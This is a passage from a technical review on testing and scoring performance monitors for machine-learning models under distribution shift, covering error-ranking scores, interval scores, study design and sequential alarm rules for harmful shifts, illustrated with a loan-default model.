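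Intervals calibrated on simulated data can fall far short of their stated coverage on real data. Developers of spacecraft navigation systems train on computer-generated images because there are almost no labelled photographs from orbit. In *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026) calibrated 90% regions for a satellite's orientation on simulated images and tested them on photographs of a physical model. Coverage was 21% to 38% under soft light and 9% to 15% under harsh light. Dolgov used a deliberately simple network, so better ones may come closer to 90%. *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction* (2026) found a smaller gap. Its 90% intervals for the energy of crystals, calibrated on computed reference data, contained 81.1% of the true values for 127 measured structures. Both studies concern single predictions, and nobody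 seems to have measured this gap for batch accuracy.

In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) restored coverage to the intended level for targets of 90% or less without using labelled photographs. They used image-translation models to make the simulated calibration images look like real ones, which left the satellite's position unchanged and the labels correct. The share of test images with plausible-looking regions that excluded the true position fell from as much as 43.5% to at most 3.3%. The method works because the simulated and real images differ only in appearance. A lender could similarly make simulated applications look like this year's real ones, but the old repayment labels would be wrong if borrowers' behaviour had changed.

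Calibrating on real data is the more direct remedy. In the crystal study, recalibrating on 49 measured structures restored coverage. A lender could calibrate on nine of its own matured quarters, the minimum for a 90% interval. That removes the need for a simulator, but the next quarter still has to be exchangeable with the nine before it. If a recession begins in the tenth quarter, the error in that quarter's accuracy estimate could easily exceed all nine earlier errors.

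## Testing whether a monitor can be trusted

A lender needs to know whether its monitor works before the next recession, so it has to test the monitor on batches where it already knows the model's true accuracy. These batches can come from matured loans or simulated drift. Each kind of output needs its own score, and some common scores can make a useless monitor look good.

### Scoring an error predictor

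An error predictor that picks loans for review should rank the base model's errors above its correct predictions. AUROC measures how well it does this, but not how often the base model is wrong. Suppose a loan model makes 10 errors in 100 decisions and the error predictor's AUROC is 0.80. A retrained model makes the same 10 errors and 10 more, which the predictor ranks above every correct decision. If the AUROC for the old errors is still 0.80, the overall AUROC rises to 0.90, although accuracy has fallen from 90% to 80%.

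The problem arises whenever a method also changes the base model. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared ConfidNet with a method that averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. On two standard photo datasets, ConfidNet ranked errors better, but the averaging method made the classifier more accurate and did better on a score that combines error ranking and accuracy.

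That score builds on accuracy at a given answer rate, such as accuracy on the 80% of loans that the predictor trusts most. To avoid choosing one rate, researchers average the error rate over all of them. If $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most trusted of $n$ predictions, the area under the risk-coverage curve is

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k.$$

Lower is better. ("Coverage" in this name means the answer rate.) Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main score in 2022, but two years later the same group found a serious flaw in it. The most trusted prediction counts in every $R_k$, so a single confident error has a very large effect. *UtilityBench* (2026) gives the weight of an error at position $j$ as

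$$\alpha_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=j}^{n}\frac{1}{k}.$$

With ten predictions, an error in first place adds 0.293 to AURC and one in last place adds 0.010. A worse system can therefore get a better score:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 1, 9, 10 | 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.324 | 0.256 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.115 | 0.170 |

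The last row is the replacement that Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It divides the undetected errors by the number of all inputs, including those the system declined to answer, and averages the result over all answer rates. With accuracy $a$, this works out as

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2.$$

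For System A, this is 0.333 × 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.115. The score always improves when accuracy or AUROC improves and the other stays the same.

The flaw affects published rankings. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found a method that was more accurate and ranked its predictions better than a rival but had a worse AURC, because a few of its 446 errors were made with high confidence. Those few errors were on ambiguous or mislabelled images. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

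AURC and AUGRC don't reflect the cost of an error if they count every error as 1. *UtilityBench* proves that two systems with errors at the same positions in the confidence ranking have the same AURC, even if one approves a bad $2,000 loan where the other approves a bad $200,000 loan. A lender can avoid this by recording the dollars lost on each error, which AUGRC allows.

Ranking scores also cannot detect bad calibration. The usual version of AURC depends only on the predicted classes and the order of the probabilities, so a monitor that averages the probabilities needs a calibration test as well. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tested shadow-detection models on overhead images of places that were not in their training data. The usual AURC, which counts right and wrong pixels, rose by 0.136. A version that uses cross-entropy, which also penalises confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, rose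 by 0.315. The two versions have different units, so these increases do not support the paper's conclusion that the usual version misses more than half of the damage.

### Plain confidence is hard to beat

Jaeger and colleagues also compared a dozen confidence scores on six image datasets, with shifts that included blurred images, new subtypes of known classes and entirely new classes. No method from the literature beat the baseline, the classifier's own highest probability, across this range, though some beat it on particular datasets. On microscope images of tissue, ConfidNet's AURC was half the baseline's (0.005 against 0.010), so a test on those images alone would have shown a large improvement. On photographs from wildlife cameras, its AURC was more than twice the baseline's (0.143 against 0.062).

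Rounding can also make plain confidence look worse than it is. Computers usually store these probabilities with 32 bits, so many values just below 1 become exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked. For one accurate network on CIFAR-10, plain confidence had an AUROC of 0.86 with 32 bits and 0.95 with 64. A new method could therefore beat the 32-bit version without being better at finding errors than the 64-bit version. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages the score over random orderings of tied predictions, which is fair but does not restore the lost ranking.

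Jaeger and colleagues argue that developers test many detectors on the wrong task. The detectors' stated purpose is to find a classifier's mistakes, but developers check whether they recognise images from another dataset. These tasks differ because a classifier can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one.

Even detectors of unusual inputs perform very differently depending on the kind of shift. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 of them on a network that reads handwritten digits. GradNorm had the highest AUROC for images with added noise, 0.89, but an AUROC of 0 for images with inverted colours, so it rated every inverted image as more normal than every ordinary one. Averaging the two scores would give about 0.45 and hide this difference.

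Later work mostly agrees with Jaeger and colleagues. *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) introduced an error detector that beat all its rivals when the classes changed but lost to plain confidence on the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews the field and still finds that elaborate scores rarely do better than simple ones. All of this evidence comes from images. The gains may be larger for tabular models, as they were for Risk Advisor on census data.

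*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) tests how well a system detects ordinary mistakes and unfamiliar inputs together. It counts any answer to an input from an unknown class as an error, and it lets the system use two thresholds, one for each problem. The score is calculated with the best possible pair of thresholds. A user such as a lender has to set thresholds before knowing the outcomes, so the score is an upper limit on what that user could achieve.

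### Scoring accuracy estimates

The usual score for a performance predictor is the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimated and true accuracy over many shifted batches. Some papers report a correlation instead, which can be very misleading. Suppose two monitors estimate the accuracy of four batches:

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Correlation | Mean absolute error |
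|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | | |
| Monitor A | 95% | 93% | 91% | 89% | 1.00 | 17 points |
| Monitor B | 88% | 83% | 68% | 62% | 0.98 | 2.25 points |

Monitor A has a perfect correlation because its estimates fall linearly with the model's true performance, but they fall far too slowly. With a threshold of 80%, it would never raise an alarm. Correlation is still useful for judging a monitor that only has to find the worst of several batches.

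The mean absolute error can also be misleading if most of the test batches are easy. Suppose accuracy is 88% in 95 batches and 60% in the other five. A monitor that always reports 88% has a mean error of only 1.4 points but misses all five failures. Testers should include this constant estimate as a baseline and report the errors for large and small shifts separately.

Chance limits how low a monitor's error can go. At 80% accuracy, the measured accuracy on a batch of 500 independent cases has a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so even a monitor given the exact probability of every error would be off by about 1.4 points on average. A much smaller reported error on batches of that size is worth checking.

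### Scoring intervals

Coverage alone is a poor test of an interval. If a model's weekly accuracy has been between 65% and 92% in nine weeks out of ten, a monitor could print "65% to 92%" every week and have 90% coverage without processing any data. Its intervals would not distinguish the best week from the worst.

The interval score combines coverage and width. For an interval from $l$ to $u$ with a stated coverage of $1-\alpha$, and a true value $y$, it is

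$$S = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\ y-u,\ 0).$$

A lower score is better. For 90% intervals, each point by which the true value falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 points of width. Suppose a monitor's accuracy estimates are off by 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 points in eight ordinary weeks, and by 8 and 12 points in two weeks of drift. The table compares three ways of putting intervals around these estimates, ignoring that accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

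| Intervals | Half-width | Coverage | Average full width | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 8 points | 90% | 16.0 | 24.0 |
| Adaptive | 3 points, or 11 under drift | 90% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Very wide | 50 points | 100% | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The fixed intervals miss the last week by 4 points, which adds 80 to their total width of 160, for an average score of 24 over the ten weeks. The adaptive intervals have the same coverage but less than half the score. For symmetric 90% intervals, the score equals twice the error of the estimate plus 20 times the asymmetric cost that Elder and colleagues used, so both measures rank monitors with the same estimates in the same order.

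The interval score is a proper scoring rule only when the level of coverage is fixed. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) gives the example of a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Lower scores are better, and the correct 90% interval has an expected score of 0.95, the correct 80% interval 0.90, and the correct 2% interval 0.51. A monitor that could choose its own level would choose a tiny interval, so testers have to set the level in advance.

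Other measures often contradict each other. In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2025) compared 13 of them on 26 datasets and warned that researchers could pick whichever makes their method look best. One of the two measures they recommend multiplies the average width by a penalty when coverage is below target. Under this formula, intervals with no width get a perfect score of zero even if they never contain the true value. Coverage and width should therefore appear next to any combined score.

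### Uncertainty characteristics curves

A single level can hide how the intervals would do at other levels. Navrátil, Elder and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Characteristics Curves*, multiply all of a monitor's half-widths $u_i$ by a factor $k$ and let $k$ vary. For estimates with errors $\delta_i$, each value of $k$ gives an average half-width and a miss rate:

$$\beta(k) = \frac{k}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i, \qquad \rho(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\delta_i > k\,u_i].$$

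The curve plots the miss rate against the average half-width, and a lower curve is better. These are four points from the curves for the ten weeks above:

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Average half-width, fixed | Average half-width, adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 3.1 |
| 20% | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 0% | 12.0 | 5.0 |

The curves cross, and a user who accepts a 20% miss rate is better off with the fixed intervals, because they can miss both weeks of drift and still stay within that rate. But the lender bought the monitor for those weeks, so low miss rates matter most here.

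The area under the curve summarises all levels. It equals the average half-width needed to just reach each true value in turn, which for fixed intervals is the mean absolute error of the estimates. In the example, the areas are 3.7 and 3.4. Navrátil and colleagues report the gain over fixed intervals around the same estimates:

$$G = \frac{A_{\text{fixed}} - A}{A_{\text{fixed}}}.$$

The gain is 7% in the example. For low miss rates alone it would be much larger.

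Comparing each monitor with fixed intervals around its own estimates matters because more accurate estimates need narrower intervals anyway. In one test, Navrátil and colleagues adjusted two methods to miss 5% of values. The first method's intervals had an average full width of 1.4, which was 36% narrower than the 2.2 needed by fixed intervals around the same estimates. The second method's intervals averaged 2.6, which was 53% wider than the 1.7 needed by fixed intervals. Over the whole curve, the second method's area was 0.733, compared with 0.597 for fixed intervals. That is 23% worse, although the paper prints 31.5%.

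On real traffic data, a network with a component that learned its own intervals gained 4.9% over fixed intervals, while intervals based on the spread of repeated predictions did 4.0% worse. Navrátil and colleagues then replaced the two axes with the average distance by which values fell outside the intervals and the average spare margin when they fell inside. With these axes, the first method gained 75.5% over fixed intervals and the second gained 15.5%. A large gain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which axes were used.

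### Designing the test

A test shows how well a monitor handles new conditions only if the testers hold those conditions out of training. If random batches from the same dataset appear in both training and testing, the test does not show how the monitor would perform on a new lender's data. Testers have to leave out whole datasets to support a claim about new lenders, types of model to support a claim about new base models, and kinds of shift to support a claim about unforeseen drift. Elder and colleagues held out datasets and a kind of drift, but not types of base model.

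Natural shifts over time and place are the most convincing tests. A lender could build a monitor on its 2013 loans, tune it on 2014 loans and test it on 2016 loans, or on loans from a region the lender had not served before. The monitor may use only information available on the date of the test. If the lender tunes it with repayments that arrived in 2017, the test on 2016 loans will be too favourable.

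The data for tuning and calibrating the monitor must also stay separate from the test data. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) is a good example. It randomly split one X-ray collection in half by patient, so that no one's scans appeared in both halves. It fitted its error predictors on 3,080 patients, then tested them on the other 3,081 and at outside hospitals. Testing on the second half shows whether the predictors work for similar patients, and testing at outside hospitals shows whether they still work in a new place. *Monitizer* also keeps tuning data separate, with different validation and test images for each kind of shift.

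### Why many scenarios can be few tests

Developers can create hundreds of drift scenarios by resampling one dataset. These scenarios share the same borrowers and columns, and often the same base model, so a monitor that fails on one is likely to fail on many others.

Suppose testers draw 300 scenarios from each of ten datasets, and a monitor's 90% intervals have 98% coverage on nine of the datasets and 18% on the tenth. Average coverage over all 3,000 scenarios is 90%. But a new lender will use the monitor on only one dataset, and these results suggest a one in ten chance that the intervals will be almost worthless for it.

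The usual error formulas overlook this. With $D$ datasets and $m$ scenarios from each, the standard error of the average coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2}{Dm}},$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of coverage between datasets and $\sigma$ the standard deviation between scenarios within a dataset. Suppose average coverage is 90%, $D$ is 15, $m$ is 300, $\tau$ is 10 points and $\sigma$ is 28 points. The standard error is then 2.6 points. Treating all 4,500 scenarios as independent would give about 0.4 points. Doubling the number of scenarios per dataset would leave the 2.6 almost unchanged, while doubling the number of datasets would lower it to 1.8.

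Testers should therefore report results for each dataset and calculate ranges by resampling whole datasets. A lender that draws 300 batches from its 2016 loans has the same problem, because the batches all reflect the economy of a single year.

### A ceiling on accuracy

A model's accuracy on the inputs it answers cannot exceed its overall accuracy divided by the fraction of inputs it answers, but some results violate this limit. Rabanser and Papernot use the limit as the ideal for selective classifiers. In a simulation in *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023), a perfect ranking reached it exactly.

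Totakura and Chakraborty (2026) trained *MetaErr*, an error predictor that sees only the image and never the base model's output. They kept the base model's accuracy low to make the task harder, and it classified 64.08% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The table shows the base model's accuracy on the images it answered when MetaErr's score chose them, either alone or averaged with the base model's confidence.

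| Answer rate | Ceiling | MetaErr alone | MetaErr with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91.54% | 91.51% | 92.54% |
| 80% | 80.10% | 80.07% | 81.10% |
| 90% | 71.20% | 71.17% | 72.19% |

The last column is impossible. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the base model was right on 6,408 of them. An accuracy of 81.10% on the 8,000 images left after withholding 2,000 would require 6,488 right answers, 80 more than the model got on the full test set.

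The same happens on the other two datasets. The combined method is above the ceiling at all 18 answer rates where the ceiling is below 100% and the system withholds some answers. A few of the rival methods' results are also above it. The figures are averages over three runs, but this cannot explain the excess, because no run can exceed its own ceiling. The tables do not show whether the error is in the overall accuracy, the accuracy on answered images, or both.

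The results for MetaErr alone on CIFAR-10 are possible but hard to believe. At a 70% answer rate, they imply that the base model had classified only about two of the 3,000 withheld images correctly. On the 100-class photographs, MetaErr alone is within 0.01 points of the ceiling at every answer rate from 30% to 90%. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and in tests by Jaeger and colleagues, plain confidence reached 0.94 and 0.87 for standard networks on these two datasets. Results this close to perfect are a reason to check whether the test labels influenced the ranking by mistake. Until someone corrects or reproduces the tables, they are not evidence that MetaErr finds errors better than plain confidence.

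## Turning estimates into alarms

A lender that receives an accuracy estimate every week must decide when to act on it. One simple rule is to raise an alarm when the whole prediction interval lies below the lowest acceptable accuracy. If that limit is 80%, an interval from 72% to 78% raises an alarm and one from 76% to 84% does not. The rule is reasonable for a single batch if the interval has its stated coverage. A monitor that runs for years needs a stricter rule, because every batch is another chance for a false alarm.

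### Harmful and harmless changes

Many monitoring tools compare new inputs with old ones and raise an alarm when they differ. With enough data, these tools detect even tiny differences, most of which don't affect accuracy. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should react only to harmful shifts, meaning those that raise the model's error beyond a set tolerance. In the earlier example, a campaign that attracted salaried borrowers would change the inputs but raise accuracy, so an alarm would only waste the lender's time and money.

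People can't reliably tell by eye which changes are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then gave it digits that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag line or moved to one side. Only moving the digits consistently raised the error by more than the tolerance of 10 percentage points, even though it looks like the least serious change. In a second test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

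### Repeated looks

Suppose each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. If each check instead pools all the data so far, the checks overlap and the chance grows more slowly, but it still grows.

Podkopaev and Ramdas showed this with simulated data. They computed an ordinary lower bound on an average at 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000 cases. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong in about 10% of simulations, as intended, but the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once soon rose well above 10%.

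One remedy is to divide the allowed 5% among the checks. If each check gets half the allowance of the one before, the tenth gets only 0.005%. If check $i$ instead gets a share proportional to $1/i^2$, the shares shrink more slowly and the tenth gets 0.03%. Both schedules are valid, but they ignore the overlap between checks and so require more data than necessary to detect a real problem.

A better remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability. If $R_t$ is the model's average error up to time $t$ and $L_t$ is the lower bound at that time, then

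$$P(\text{there is a } t \ge 1 \text{ with } R_t < L_t) \le \delta.$$

A betting game is one way to construct such bounds. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that a loan model's error rate is above 20%. Each wrong prediction multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8, and each right one multiplies it by 0.8. If the error rate is exactly 20%, the game is fair, because 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1. In a fair or unfavourable game, the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the game lasts. Reaching $20 is therefore evidence against an error rate of 20% or less, and the lender can check the balance after every loan. If the true error rate is 40%, the gambler typically reaches $20 after about 30 loans. At 30%, it takes about 150.

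To get a lower bound, a program plays this game against every possible error rate. The bound is the smallest rate against which the gambler has not yet reached $20. This version assumes that the error rate stays constant. When the rate may drift, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different bound, which applies to the average error so far.

### The rule with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas compare two bounds. The upper bound $U_0$ on the source error comes from a labelled test set, and the lower bound $L_t$ on the production error comes from labelled production cases. The system raises an alarm when

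$$L_t > U_0 + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the tolerance. If each bound has a 5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss that cannot exceed some maximum. It allows any kind of shift, including concept shift, and the production data may keep changing.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple margin for the source error. With $n$ labelled cases and a failure probability of $\delta$, the margin is

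$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 1000}} \approx 0.039$$

for 1,000 cases and 5%, or about 3.9 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Bounds that adapt to the variance of the errors can be tighter, and in one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations they reduced the margin for 1,000 cases to about 2.5 points.

In the two-bin example, the loan model was wrong on 12.2% of its test loans. With 1,000 test loans, the upper bound on its error rate is 16.1%, and adding a tolerance of 5 points sets the alarm threshold at 21.1%. If the production error is 28.6%, the lower bound passes this threshold once it is less than 7.5 points below the production error. By Hoeffding's formula, this takes about 270 labelled loans for a single planned check, and more for a bound that holds at all times.

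The open-source Python library MAPIE includes this rule. In its example *Detect harmful shifts with RiskMonitoring*, the upper bound on source error is 8.0%, the threshold is 13.0%, and the program updates its bound after every 25 labelled cases. It raised no alarm on a stable stream of 800 cases, but it raised alarms on streams with sudden and gradual shifts.

Because the rule tracks the average error since deployment, a long period of low error delays the alarm. Suppose the loan model has an error rate of 12.2% on its first 10,000 loans and 30% after that. The average doesn't reach 21.1% until another 10,000 loans later. One solution is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any test does. This has a weaker guarantee. With $\delta$ = 5%, it guarantees only that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/0.05 = 20 steps. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations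 under Unknown Shift* (Timans, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses betting to test for violations of an error limit in a changing data stream, also with control over false alarms.

The rule also works when labels arrive late, but the alarm is then late too, by years in the case of loans.

### Tracking predicted errors without labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the bank J.P. Morgan, adapts the rule for cases where no production labels are available. Simply replacing each true error with an error predictor's estimate and tracking the mean is unreliable, because if the estimates are 10 points too low on new borrowers, the bound is too.

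Amoukou and colleagues use the error predictor only to separate high errors from low ones. A predictor can do this fairly well even if it is poor at estimating the size of errors. They use labelled calibration data to choose two thresholds, one above which a true error counts as high and one above which a predicted error is high enough to flag a case.

Suppose a model predicts how many dollars each borrower will repay, and the lender has 1,000 calibration loans:

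| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True error above $400 | 125 | 75 | 200 |
| True error of $400 or less | 25 | 775 | 800 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The flags catch 125 of the 200 high errors, a power of 62.5%. Of the 150 flags, 25 are false, so the false discovery proportion is 16.7%. A program tries many pairs of thresholds, discards those with a false discovery proportion of 20% or more, and keeps the pair with the highest power.

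In production, the monitor tracks the share of flagged cases. Let $F$ mean that a case is flagged and $H$ that its true error is high. With $P_t$ for production up to time $t$ and $P_0$ for source data,

$$P_t(H) \ge P_t(F) - P_t(F \text{ and not } H) \ge P_t(F) - P_0(F \text{ and not } H).$$

The first step holds because some high errors are not flagged. The second assumes that false flags are no more common in production than in the source data. If the flagged share rises from 15% to 30%, at least 30% − 2.5% = 27.5% of the new loans have high errors, before allowing for sampling error.

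Amoukou and colleagues propose two versions of the alarm. The strict version compares the 27.5% with the share of all source loans that have high errors, which is 20%. With a margin of 3.9 points on each source estimate, the lower bound on the 27.5% is at most 23.6% and the upper bound on the 20% is 23.9%, so this version would never raise an alarm, even though the flagged share has doubled. The sensitive version compares the 27.5% with the share of source loans that were both flagged and had high errors, which is 12.5%. The upper bound on that share is 16.4%, so this version raises an alarm once the margin on the production share falls below 7.2 points.

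Comparing 27.5% with 12.5% is equivalent to comparing 30% with 15%, because the 2.5% of false flags cancels out. The sensitive version therefore tests whether the flagged share has risen by more than the margins and the tolerance. Its guarantee is narrower because it covers only flagged high errors. If high errors that previously went unflagged are now flagged, the alarm can sound even if the total number of high errors has not changed.

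### How a shift can break the guarantee

Both versions control false alarms only if false flags don't become more common. Suppose a campaign attracts many self-employed applicants, whom the error predictor usually flags, but the economy is strong and the loan model predicts their repayments well. The flagged share rises to 30%. Real high errors still make up 12.5 percentage points of that share, and false flags make up the other 17.5. The sensitive version would raise an alarm even though flagged high errors are no more common.

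Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption on their test data, where they had the true errors. It held in only about half of the shifts. In the other half, false flags usually rose by less than one percentage point, which they consider too little to matter. A cautious user could raise the tolerance by one point, which has the same effect in the formula as subtracting one point of extra false flags.

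The assumption says nothing about missed alarms. Like every monitor without labels, this one remains silent under a pure concept shift.

### Results without labels

Amoukou and colleagues tested the sensitive version on four public datasets about house prices, bicycle rentals, home loans and health. They removed part of the training data, such as 80% of the cases above the median of one feature, and gradually reintroduced similar cases in production. They also trained a model on one state's 2014 US census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then tested it on other states and years.

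| Test | What the monitor tracks | Power | False discovery proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shifts | Share of flagged cases | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Simulated shifts | Mean predicted error | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Census data | Share of flagged cases | 0.48 | 0.019 |
| Census data | Mean predicted error | 0.01 | 0.19 |

Power here is the share of harmful shifts that raise an alarm, and the false discovery proportion is the share of alarms that are false. The error predictors were weak. In the simulated shifts, they explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors (R² of 0.10 to 0.26).

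The results on simulated shifts are hard to compare because each method had its own definition of harm. A shift counted as harmful if the same method would have raised an alarm using the true errors. Of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were harmful for the flagged share but only 1,218 for the mean error. A monitor that raised alarms at random would therefore have a false discovery proportion of about 59% for the flagged share and 83% for the mean. Applying the published rates to these totals suggests that roughly 7% of harmless shifts raised a false alarm with the flagged share and 9% with the mean. This calculation is rough because the published rates are averages across datasets, but the difference is much smaller than the one between the published false discovery proportions of 0.11 and 0.41.

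The census test is fairer because both methods defined harm the same way, as any increase in error over the calibration data. Tracking the mean predicted error found almost nothing. Tracking the flagged share found about half of the harmful shifts, on average 427 cases after the shift began, and only about one alarm in 50 was false. The strict version had even fewer false alarms (0.4%) but detected far fewer harmful shifts, and it found none in the house price data. These monitors are much better at avoiding false alarms than at catching every problem, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove to a lender that a model still works.

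### Adding a few true labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid the assumption about false flags by using a small number of true labels. They apply the prediction-powered inference described earlier at every step of a stream, with another model supplying synthetic labels for the many unlabelled cases. The estimated error at each step is

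$$\hat{R} = \eta\,\tilde{R}_{\text{unlabelled}} + R_{\text{labelled}} - \eta\,\tilde{R}_{\text{labelled}},$$

where $R$ uses true labels, $\tilde{R}$ uses synthetic ones and $\eta$ sets how much weight the synthetic labels get.

Suppose a lender has true labels for 100 loans and synthetic labels for these and 1,500 others. On the 100 loans, the model's error is 25% by the true labels and 18% by the synthetic ones. On the other 1,500, it is 20% by the synthetic labels. With $\eta$ = 1, the estimate is 20% + 25% − 18% = 27%. With $\eta$ = 0, it is the 25% from the true labels alone. The first estimate is higher because the lower synthetic-label error on the 100 loans is evidence that they were slightly easier than the rest.

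The estimate is correct on average for any $\eta$ chosen from past data, however bad the synthetic labels are. Bad labels only make it less precise. With $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled cases per step, the value that minimises the variance is

$$\eta^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(\text{true loss},\ \text{synthetic loss})}{(1 + n/N)\,\text{Var}(\text{synthetic loss})}.$$

If the two losses are unrelated, $\eta^*$ is zero and the monitor uses only the true labels. Zhang and colleagues estimate $\eta^*$ from the previous 60 steps. They then apply the same alarm rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same kind of guarantee for any shift.

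The guarantee still requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current cases. Such a sample is hard to get in lending because defaults become known sooner than repayments. Using only the first labels from new loans would therefore make the model look far worse than it is.

In the experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. The first test gradually added noise to photographs, and a larger network supplied the synthetic labels. The true error passed the allowed level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and monitoring with true labels alone did so at about step 800. A label-free monitor by Schirmer and others raised no alarm in the period tested. Zhang and colleagues did not test the monitor by Amoukou and colleagues.

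The second test monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as the questions became harder. The error passed the allowed level at step 280, and the alarms came at about step 500 with synthetic labels and 530 without. Better labelling models led to earlier alarms, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 and step 509 with a small 3-billion-parameter model. When Zhang and colleagues fixed $\eta$ at 1 instead of adapting it, the alarm with the 3-billion-parameter model came at step 528, almost as late as with no synthetic labels.

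These gains are modest. In the photograph test, synthetic labels shortened the delay between the error becoming too high and the alarm from 200 steps to 160, which reduced the number of true labels needed by 40. By the time of the alarm, the monitor had still used 760 true labels and 11,400 unlabelled photographs. Its total false-alarm allowance was 25%, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays. Synthetic labels can also slow the alarm down, because they widen the range of possible values of the estimate from [0, 1] to [−$\eta$, 1 + $\eta$]. The wider range loosens the bound unless the synthetic labels reduce the variance enough to compensate.

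### Tests based on disagreement

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2023) introduces Detectron, which trains new classifiers to agree with the base model on source data and disagree with it as much as possible on a new batch. If the classifiers can easily do both, the source data don't determine how to classify the new cases, and the base model's predictions on them may be unreliable.

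Agreement on source data has priority. Each agreement there is worth one point, and each disagreement on a batch of $m$ cases is worth $1/(m+1)$ points. With 50 new cases, disagreeing on all of them is worth 50/51 of a point, less than one agreement on source data. Detectron trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the cases where the earlier ones still agree with the base model, and records the share of cases where at least one of them disagrees with it. It then repeats the procedure on 100 random samples of source data and raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch is higher than on 95% of these samples. A second version uses the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead of the disagreement rate.

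Detectron needs the source data during use and has to train new classifiers for each batch. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) removes both requirements with a method called D3M. The base model's last layer outputs a probability distribution over possible scores. For each batch, D3M draws many sets of predictions from this distribution, records the highest rate of disagreement with the model's usual predictions, and compares it with stored rates from source data. D3M needs little enough computation to run on a small device, but it doesn't suit a finished model that lacks such a layer.

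The table shows how often each method detected known harmful shifts with batches of 10, 20 and 50 cases.

| Method | Changed photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | Tissue slides from other hospitals | Heart patients from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best older method for each batch size | 33%, 52%, 74% | 42%, 62%, 89% | 15%, 51%, 98% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
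| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |
| D3M | 40%, 45%, 74% | 89%, 93%, 99% | 38%, 25%, 69% |

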